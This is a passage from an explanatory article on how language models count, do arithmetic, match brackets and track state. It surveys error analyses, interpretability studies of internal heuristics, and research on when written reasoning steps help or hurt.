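But other methods besides long multiplication can produce such errors. Someone could estimate 34 × 29 as 35 × 30 = 1,050, work out separately that 4 × 9 ends in 6, and answer with the nearest number that ends in 6. That gives 1,046, which is wrong by exactly 60. The estimate is a pattern judgement, and the last digit needs only the times table. As the estimates improve, more of the errors fall within 100 of the right answer, so the share in the last column rises without any long multiplication.

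Sato also found that carries hurt larger models more, relative to their overall accuracy. This would happen if a model followed the written method and sometimes made mistakes. It would also happen if the model estimated the product, because problems without carries have small digits, such as 21 × 34, and small products are easier to estimate closely. The Qwen results are good evidence that larger models rely less on remembered products, but they don't show which method replaced memory. Researchers who looked inside other models found that they do arithmetic with collections of rough heuristics.

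### Counting identical letters

Multiplication mixes several skills, so counting is a cleaner test. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many times the letter "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and required a single number as the reply. The sequence started at one letter and grew by one with each question, up to a maximum of 3,000.

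Their measure, counting capacity, is the length at which a model stops giving exact answers most of the time. They chose it over the length of the first mistake because the first mistake is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some length beyond its first mistake.

The median capacity was 50 letters. The best was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on. Newer models were not reliably better:

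| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the smaller gaps here mean little. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text that the models could accept grew about 80-fold. (The 2023 figure rests on only four models, and the tests do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.)

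Below their capacity, models do seem to count. Guessing among the four most likely values each time would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right at more than half of the first 49 lengths. Accuracy also drops suddenly. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to about 313 letters and at most 20% of the time from 345 letters on. If models were estimating length with gradually decreasing precision, their accuracy would fall more slowly.

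Past its capacity, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths up to 479. This model reasons before it answers, so it may have dropped the hundred in its written working. But Gemma 4 26B, which answered immediately, was most often wrong by exactly ten. Neither model was multiplying, so errors that are multiples of ten don't by themselves show that a model is doing long multiplication.

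Dai and Fan tested 77 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made no difference to the median capacity, though the typical model wrote 224 times as much. They suggest that this is because the letters are identical. A note such as "40 so far" is useless if the model can't locate the last letter it counted. The same kind of note helps a great deal on tasks where each step has a name that the model can find again.

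GPT-5.2 can count 113 letters but accepts an unbalanced string of eleven brackets as balanced. Some of the gap arises because the bracket result records a first mistake, while the letter result records the point where mistakes become the majority, which comes much later. The tasks also differ, because a bracket string mixes two symbols and requires comparing their counts. When Dai and Fan mixed the target letter with others, six open models answered correctly only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in a uniform row.

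Dai and Fan also compared counting capacity with 66 other benchmarks. After controlling for general ability, they found that capacity still correlated with the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR (a partial correlation of 0.74). The link is striking for such an artificial test, but it rests on 24 models, and it is unclear whether knowing a model's capacity improves predictions of task length. In the first version of the study, published in May 2026, Dai and Fan concluded more strongly that models cannot stably execute simple rules. They also measured capacity differently, by allowing an average error of up to 5%. In the current version, they say that counting may be neither necessary nor sufficient for long tasks.

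### Tokens that hide the symbols

Merged tokens, which readers suspected in GPT-3's case, could also have misled GPT-5.2. If its failed string arrived as two tokens, one for the five opening brackets and one for the six closing ones, the model would have to know that the first is worth +5 and the second −6, instead of adding or subtracting 1 at each bracket. If it treated the second as −5, the total would be 0 and the string would seem balanced, which is the mistake GPT-5.2 made.

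Merged tokens are a possible but undemonstrated cause of counting failures, and they can't account for all of them. Dai and Fan separated the letters in their sequences with commas, yet every model whose limit they could establish still lost count. GPT-3 also failed on Breitman's brackets, even with spaces between them.

How far a model can count depends on the symbols used. Dai and Fan tried eleven combinations of item and separator on 16 models. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs (§). Llama 4 Maverick reached 55 with "a" and 5 with "aa". Within each model, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale). The models still ranked in roughly the same order from one combination to the next.

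This is some of the clearest evidence that models don't count with a general rule. A rule like "add one for each item" would work equally well for any item, so a method that works for 89 letters with commas but fails at 20 with section signs must depend on what the text looks like.

### When the right answer is unlikely text

In an older experiment, accuracy similarly depended on the output. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave models tasks with one correct answer and varied how probable that answer was as English text. GPT-4 put a reversed list of words back in order 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence, and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one.

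They also used a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. One message said that some names were "chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". The encoded word was "punagrq", which differs by one letter from "punatrq", the encoding of "changed".

McCoy and colleagues explain this with the kind of calculation that Holmes used for the wet lawn. A model weighs how well each candidate fits the coded text, but also how likely the candidate is in the first place. Suppose its imperfect decoding favours "chanted" by 3 to 1, while "changed" is 20 times likelier in such a sentence (both numbers are invented). The odds are then

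20 ÷ 3 ≈ 7 to 1 in favour of "changed"

For someone who decodes perfectly, the first ratio is infinite, so the second makes no difference. Prior probability matters only when the model is unsure of the procedure, but then it can easily determine the answer. Relying on prior probability is sensible when choosing between explanations but harmful when decoding a cipher.

GPT-4 also did better on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones of the same difficulty. On a shift cipher, it decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common on the web, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. A person who understood the procedure would only need to change the number. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much more accurate on the cipher when it wrote out its steps, but that these effects remained.

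The models in that study are now old, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The bias toward likely text has not entirely disappeared, however. When GPT-4 counted the words in a list, its accuracy jumped at multiples of ten, which are more common in writing than their neighbours. In Dai and Fan's much newer results, models that had lost count also tended to settle on round numbers, but for counts below their capacity they usually got both 29 and 30 right.

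## What do models compute inside instead of the textbook procedure?

Researchers can rarely tell how a model works from its wrong answers. In Sato's multiplication tests, an answer exactly 60 too high could come from either a slip in long multiplication or a rough estimate. To tell such methods apart, researchers look inside the model. They have found some exact procedures, though seldom the textbook ones, and more often many approximate parts that together single out one answer.

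### Reading a quantity, then altering it

A transformer's activations are the numbers in its vectors. To find out whether the activations contain a quantity, such as the running balance of a bracket string, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the quantity from the activations. If the probe predicts accurately on new strings, the activations contain the information, but the transformer may not use it.

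Researchers test whether a model uses information in its activations by altering them and seeing whether the answer changes. They can delete part of the activations, or copy in activations from a run on a different input, which is known as patching. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state and uses it to find the capital, within a single forward pass.

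Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may have little effect on the model's accuracy. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 or more kinds of bracket. A probe could read the nesting depth from the activations, but removing the directions that the probe relied on hardly affected accuracy. When they blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one point. Further tests suggested that the depth signal helps attention find the right bracket, but the probe alone would have made depth look far more important than it was.

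### Subtraction with rough rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used both techniques to study how language models do arithmetic. Their main example was Meta's Llama3-8B. It reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it never receives the separate digits that the school method needs.

Nikankin and colleagues first patched parts of the model to find which ones mattered for problems like "226 − 68 =". In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the model's success. A neuron here is one unit of the small network that follows attention in each layer. They then plotted each neuron's activity for different pairs of numbers. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a simple feature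 of the numbers, such as the first number being even. The researchers could sort 91% of the important neurons into simple types like these, which they call heuristics.

A few heuristics together can determine that 226 − 68 is 158, though no single one does. In this illustration, the first rule comes from the study, but the other two and all the scores are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
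| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 2 if the answer is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 2 if the answer ends in 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Add 1 if the answer is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

If the last rule fails to respond, 158 and 168 tie, and a little noise can make the answer wrong by exactly ten.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The remaining heuristics often still gave the right answer. Switching off neurons from several relevant heuristics at once lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from irrelevant ones.

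The problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than the problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The difference in support was small, so it probably explains only part of the failures. The researchers chose the categories of heuristic themselves, and they note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

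Transformers can learn sound arithmetic procedures. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer only to add whole numbers. They verified its complete algorithm, including the rare cases, and knew of no input on which it failed. So the heuristics in Llama3-8B probably come more from its training on general text than from the transformer design.

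### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced an addition in more detail, using a method introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained "features" to stand in for the model's neurons, which are often harder to interpret, and traced which features activate which. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths.

| Path | What the features respond to | Result |
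| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

Of the nearby numbers ending in 5 (85, 95 and 105), only 95 is close to 92, so the rough path's error of three doesn't change the answer. If the model picks the nearest number with the right ending, any estimate between 90 and 100 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 leads to 85. At school we would add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Here the rough estimate replaces the carry, although the model, when asked, described carrying the 1.

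The last-digit path relies on memory, but it has some of the flexibility people expect of a rule, because the same memorised sum works in a bibliography as well as in a calculation. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also became active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

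Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more geometric account. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by rotation, like someone adding hours on a clock face. Suppose that one full turn covers ten numbers, so that each step is 36°. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, we add the angles for 6 and 9:

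6 × 36° + 9 × 36° = 540° = one full turn + 180°

and 180° is five steps, so the sum ends in 5. An angle can take any value, but the digit comes out right as long as the total is off by less than 18°. This may be compatible with the other findings. Nikankin and colleagues argued that an earlier discovery of similar repeating patterns described one part of a larger mechanism.

In all these accounts, approximate quantities produce an exact answer because the right answer scores far enough above nearby ones. The difference between judging by pattern and following a procedure is therefore partly one of degree. As the approximations become more accurate, the model's answers become harder to distinguish from those of a procedure, at least on problems like those it was trained on.

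### Estimating how full a line is

Emails and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text also has to predict where the lines break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines can hold 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop. With the space before it, that takes 10 characters, but only 8 are left, so the model starts a new line.

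Claude 3.5 Haiku combines several rough estimates of the number of characters in the line, whereas the textbook procedure would add up the exact lengths of the tokens. The estimates come from certain heads (attention operations that run side by side within a layer) in the model's first layer. These heads multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by about four, the average length of a token, then correct for tokens that are unusually long or short. The sum of their estimates is more accurate than any one of them, and heads in the next layer refine it. Even so, a probe trained on these early layers was typically off by about five characters.

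The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65. The stretches get wider as the count rises, so the model represents large counts less precisely.

The curve is useful because attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results. If the count and the line width are points on a circle of radius 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is highest when the points coincide. If they were single numbers, comparing 42 with 50 would give 42 × 50 = 2,100. The product would keep growing with the count, so nothing would stand out when the line was nearly full.

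If each character takes up 2° of the circle, a width of 50 characters is at 100°. To detect a line with 8 characters left, an attention head rotates the count forward by 16° before comparing it with the width.

| Characters in the line | Angle after rotation | Cosine of the difference from 100° |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 56° | 0.72 |
| 41 | 98° | 0.9994 |
| 42 | 100° | 1 |

If the model placed character counts on a plain circle, a half-empty line would be easy to tell from a nearly full one, but 41 characters would be hard to tell from 42. The model's curve has extra twists that spread neighbouring counts further apart. The model also uses several attention heads that each rotate the count by a different amount, and together they locate the end of the line more precisely than one head could.

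Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. When they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for other counts, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line.

They also disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by inserting "@@" into the text, even when the line was as full as before. In files that record changes to a program, "@@" is a marker after which the line count may have to restart. Some of the counting heads attended to the inserted marker as well as to the previous line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that caused serious disruption came mostly from code. Someone adding up token lengths would treat "@@" as two more characters, but the model's count also depends on what the characters usually mean. Something similar might partly explain why Dai and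 Fan's models could count much further with some separators than with others, although the two tasks are quite different.

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compared models with public parameters and found that size alone did not determine how well they predicted line breaks.

### Shortcuts for following a sequence of changes

A slightly wrong character count matters only when the next word nearly fills the line. Errors matter more in state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of a situation as a sequence of operations changes it, because one missed swap can make every later answer wrong.

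In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) tested transformers on 19 tasks of this kind, including parity and shuffles of five objects. The sequences had 100 steps, but the models had at most 16 layers, so they could not use a separate layer for each step. The best training run for each task still reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences like those in training.

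One way to save layers is to combine the operations before applying them. Take three objects in the order ABC and four swaps: the first two objects, the last two, the first two again and the last two again. Step by step, the order changes like this:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → CAB

But a swap of the first two followed by a swap of the last two always has the same effect, which is to move the first object to the end. Both pairs of swaps do this, so we can also go:

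ABC → BCA → CAB

A transformer can work out the effect of every pair of consecutive swaps at once in one layer, then combine the pairs into fours in the next. Each layer doubles the number of swaps covered, so 100 swaps need seven layers in principle, because 2⁷ = 128. Liu and colleagues proved that a shortcut like this exists for any machine with a fixed number of states. This fits the theory that a transformer of fixed depth probably can't follow five cups through any number of swaps, since each doubling of that number requires another layer.

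In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) checked whether trained models work this way. They trained fairly small GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow 100 shuffles of three or five objects, then patched activations layer by layer. In many models, the length of input combined by each layer grew exponentially with depth, as expected under the pairing method. They found no sign that any model simulated the shuffles one at a time.

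Other models first worked out whether the shuffling amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps. This parity rules out half the possible arrangements, or 60 of the 120 for five objects. The models then used something like the pairing method to choose among the rest. They received a correction after every shuffle in training, which may have made parity easier to learn than in the experiments where transformers struggled with it. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

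The pairing method is as exact as the step-by-step one, so a model that doesn't follow the textbook procedure isn't necessarily judging by pattern. But the models were less reliable than the method, since their accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the training length and then dropped steeply. In models that used parity first, parity stayed correct at longer lengths than the full arrangement did. Li and colleagues caution that their test results are consistent with the pairing method but can't prove that a model uses exactly that method.

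Parity on its own shows another way a shortcut can fail. Liu and colleagues suspected that their models counted the 1s and then looked up whether the count was even. In a random string of 100 digits, the count is usually close to 50, and fewer than one string in a billion has 80 or more 1s. The models saw at most a million strings, so they had almost certainly never learned whether 80 is even. As expected, the models' accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of 1s.

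Some state tracking is less demanding. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) ranks tasks by how much the updates interact. The easiest tasks only require looking up values that never change. In the next easiest, a new value can replace an old one. Harder tasks include updates that depend on the current state, as when a 1 flips the parity.

### Bracket circuits

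With several kinds of bracket, the textbook procedure keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the latest on top. The two-layer transformer constructed by Yao and colleagues attends from each closing bracket to the top of the stack. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that most of their trained models did not do this. The models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training, but their attention patterns varied between training runs almost as much as random patterns would.

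Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can handle brackets while giving every position equal attention. Matched pairs must cancel out, so that inserting "()" into a string doesn't change what the model predicts next. An attention pattern that looks nothing like a stack can meet this requirement because the other parts of the network perform the rest of the computation. In practice the cancellation was imperfect, and the models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Training the models to ignore extra matched pairs improved their results on long strings.

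In contrast, Sharma and colleagues' models gave about 98% or more of their attention to the matching bracket. Those models handled at least ten times as many kinds of bracket, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that one can't infer a model's method from the task alone.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with nearly all connections set to zero, which made it easier to study how the models close brackets. One task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit responsible has only four connections. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

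This method has the weakness that Hahn's theory predicts for averages. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a list with one has 0.1, so the circuit gets both right. After 40 tokens, the list with two has an average of 0.05, so the circuit mistakes it for a list with one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability, with all their connections, failed the same way.

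In larger models, many parts contribute to the choice, and some of them are wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on short lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. All seven handled one and two brackets, but the GPT-2 models never got four right. In the code model CodeLlama-7b, one attention head favoured the correct number almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. Most other heads and neurons were right in only some cases. One neuron could only raise the scores of three and four closing brackets together, so it raised the score of three even when the line needed four.

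Rai and colleagues then increased the influence of the most reliable parts, and some models went from 0% to nearly 100%. This is strong evidence that those models already contained a usable mechanism that the unreliable parts had outweighed. It is weaker evidence of a general bracket procedure, because every test line followed one of four templates, with only a number changed. An earlier study of CodeLlama-7b, *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025), also found heads that precisely tracked how many brackets were already closed but didn't always favour the right number still to come.

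*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a 26-component circuit that is closer to the textbook procedure. Early components identify each bracket and update a code for which kinds of bracket are open at each level, and later ones use it to determine which kind has to close next. When the researchers removed this code, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. So the model uses something like a stack, but it still gets more than a third of the closing brackets wrong.

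### Weighing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also traced an example of explanatory reasoning. They told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

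The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but the model's features for it became active. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a competing explanation, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits those disorders.

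This looks a lot like ECHO, except that nobody had to type in the hypotheses or specify what they explain. It also resembles the addition circuit, because several partial contributions combine to favour one answer. An addition goes wrong if the rough estimate is off by a few units too many, but a diagnosis with a clear lead would probably stay the same after a similar error in the weight given to the headache.

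However, the example was a textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question because it helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the features for a blocked artery received only weak input from the symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

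## What changes when the steps are written out or handed to a program?

The circuits that add 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku run in one forward pass, where the number of layers limits how many operations can happen in sequence. When a model writes out its steps, that limit applies to each step but not to the whole problem.

### Text as memory

Within a forward pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed at the same position and at earlier ones, but the top layer can't send its result back to the bottom. Writing a token makes this possible, because the next pass reads that token in at the lowest layer. A 96-layer model that writes 50 tokens before its answer makes 51 passes, so up to 51 × 96 = 4,896 layers of processing can run in sequence instead of 96.

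Here is what a model could write for the string that GPT-5.2 misjudged, with five opening brackets and six closing ones.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol, copied | ( | ( | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) | ) | ) |
| Balance, written | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The model needs only the 0 before the last number and the eleventh bracket to write that number. It is below 0, so the string is unbalanced. The position numbers also help the model avoid the difficulty that Dai and Fan's models had with identical letters.

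When there are several kinds of bracket, the model can write out the open brackets instead of a number. For "([)]", it would write "(" and then "([". The third symbol, ")", doesn't match the last open bracket, "[".

Writing out the steps also makes each output sensitive to less of the input. A direct answer to a parity problem with 100 digits has to depend on all of them, but each written step depends only on the previous "odd" or "even" and the next digit. The model still has to pick out the right digit from the string.

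### How much power the written steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes out. The results depend on how that number compares with n, the number of symbols in the input.

| Written steps | Steps for 1,000 symbols | What a transformer can do |
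| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Slightly more at most |
| About n | About 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, such as following five cups |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Also decide whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems in P |

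P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Merrill and Sabharwal could not find any problem for which a logarithmic number of written steps helps. A linear number makes a clear difference, assuming, as most theorists do, that TC⁰ does not contain the five-cup game. The model can write the new order of the objects after every swap, so each step handles only one swap.

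Their proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine. Memory is the difficult part, because the transformer has to find the machine's last visit to a cell to know what the cell contains. It works out the machine's position by averaging the machine's past moves, so the same cell can get different numbers at different steps. For example, cell 3 is represented as 3/12 at step 12 and as 3/30 at step 30.

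The solution is to store 1/12 alongside 3/12, or 1/30 alongside 3/30. The pairs (3/12, 1/12) and (3/30, 1/30) point in the same direction as (3, 1), so layer normalisation rescales them to the same code, which is about (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to length 1. Cell 4 gives (0.97, 0.24). When attention compares the codes, two visits to cell 3 score 1, while cells 3 and 4 score about 0.997. So the memory can be exact, but it again depends on telling nearly equal numbers apart.

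The proof assumes an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified normalisation, and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result for fixed precision, in which written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need a growing number of layers.

These theorems say that suitable parameters exist. They don't say that training finds them, or that a trained model gets every step right.

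### The arithmetic of error

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, regardless of what happened at the other steps. The probability of n correct steps in a row is

(1 − e)ⁿ

For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 | About 7 |
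| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | About 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 690 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | About 6,900 |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, used it to argue that language models are doomed to fail at long outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the last column. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets the model complete tasks ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of short questions.

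The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant and that one error ruins the result. Real models can do better than it predicts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* points out that models often correct themselves partway through, and that most of the risk of error may come from a few key tokens. As an invented example, if 10 of 100 tokens each have a 1% error rate and the other 90 each have a 0.01% rate, the chance of a text with no errors is about 90%, compared with 37% if all 100 had a 1% rate.

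Errors can also cancel. If each of 100 parity steps has a 1% chance of a slip, the final answer is right about 57% of the time, because an even number of slips leaves it unchanged. That is of little practical use, since guessing is right 50% of the time.

Whether errors cluster in a few runs matters more. If nine runs in ten contain no errors and the tenth goes wrong at 10% of its steps, the average error rate is 1%, but 90% of the runs are perfect. An error rate averaged over many runs can therefore make long tasks look less likely to succeed than they are.

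The formula overestimates success when the error rate rises during the task, or when one mistake causes others. Sinha and colleagues found both. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out intermediate steps. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than half of its runs still free of errors after 15 turns.

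To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the transcripts so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier totals were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone but still did worse after a history of errors.

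Readers of the AI Dungeon transcript suspected something similar in 2020. Sinha and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence because they changed only the earlier answers. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those totals.

A wrong step can still cause further errors later in the same piece of reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer usually was too, and concludes that people overstate these models' ability to correct themselves. *FoE* (2026) describes how later steps reuse a wrong value or assumption, so fixing one resulting error does not prevent new ones. But harder questions also produce more wrong first steps, so a wrong first step may not be the cause of every wrong answer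 that follows it. Question difficulty could also explain AbductionBench's finding that models made more errors when they wrote more steps.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, estimated how fast the error rate grows. In their puzzles, a model must put up to 16 items into a given order by repeatedly swapping neighbours. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. In their fitted curve, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. They also found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely.

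A constant error rate of 3% would predict 74% and 40%, fairly close to the observed figures, so the rise is modest over this range. Longer puzzles are also harder to plan, because the model must find the swaps as well as track them. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to attention spreading over more text, much as in Hahn's theory, but their evidence is a correlation.

Written steps made a large difference in Sinha and colleagues' test when the model had to add many numbers in one turn. Without any working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not reliably add more than six. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply a mistake about once in 10,000 steps:

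0.2231 ÷ 2,176 ≈ 0.0001, where 0.2231 is −ln 0.8

These models date from 2025, and the best models of late 2026 can probably do better. Addition is also an easy test of serial work, because a model can add the numbers in groups and in any order.

### Where written steps help

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences for comparisons between a chain of thought and a direct answer. They found 1,218 comparisons in 110 papers.

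| Type of task | Average gain from a chain of thought, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Symbol manipulation, such as tracking objects or sorting words | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| Everything else | 0.7 |

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same division. A chain of thought raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but made little or no difference on questions about everyday situations. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

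This roughly fits the idea that written steps mainly serve as memory for a procedure. Holmes has little to write down when three cues already favour rain. Murder mysteries fell in between, with moderate gains. Sprague and colleagues call these mysteries "semi-symbolic" because a simple rule about motive, means and opportunity identifies the murderer, but a reader needs common sense to decide which suspect had all three.

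The division is not absolute, since on the ART stories the small models in AbductionBench gained noticeably from writing out their reasoning, while the larger ones gained less. Perhaps a small model has to write out what a larger one can work out in a single pass. Sprague and colleagues also studied models that were only prompted to think step by step, before developers began to train reasoning models on long chains of thought.

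On some tasks, writing out the steps made the answers worse. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets that require inferring a rule from examples. For instance, a model might see that 2, 7, 4 becomes 7, 4 and that 9, 1, 5 becomes 1, 5, then have to apply the same rule to a new list. Direct answers were right about 30% of the time, and answers after a chain of thought about 25%. The gap was widest for puzzles with grids of symbols, so writing out the steps doesn't necessarily help just because a task involves symbols.

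Part of the cause was the distance between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. When they moved the model's reasoning in front of the examples, accuracy rose substantially but remained lower than when models answered directly.

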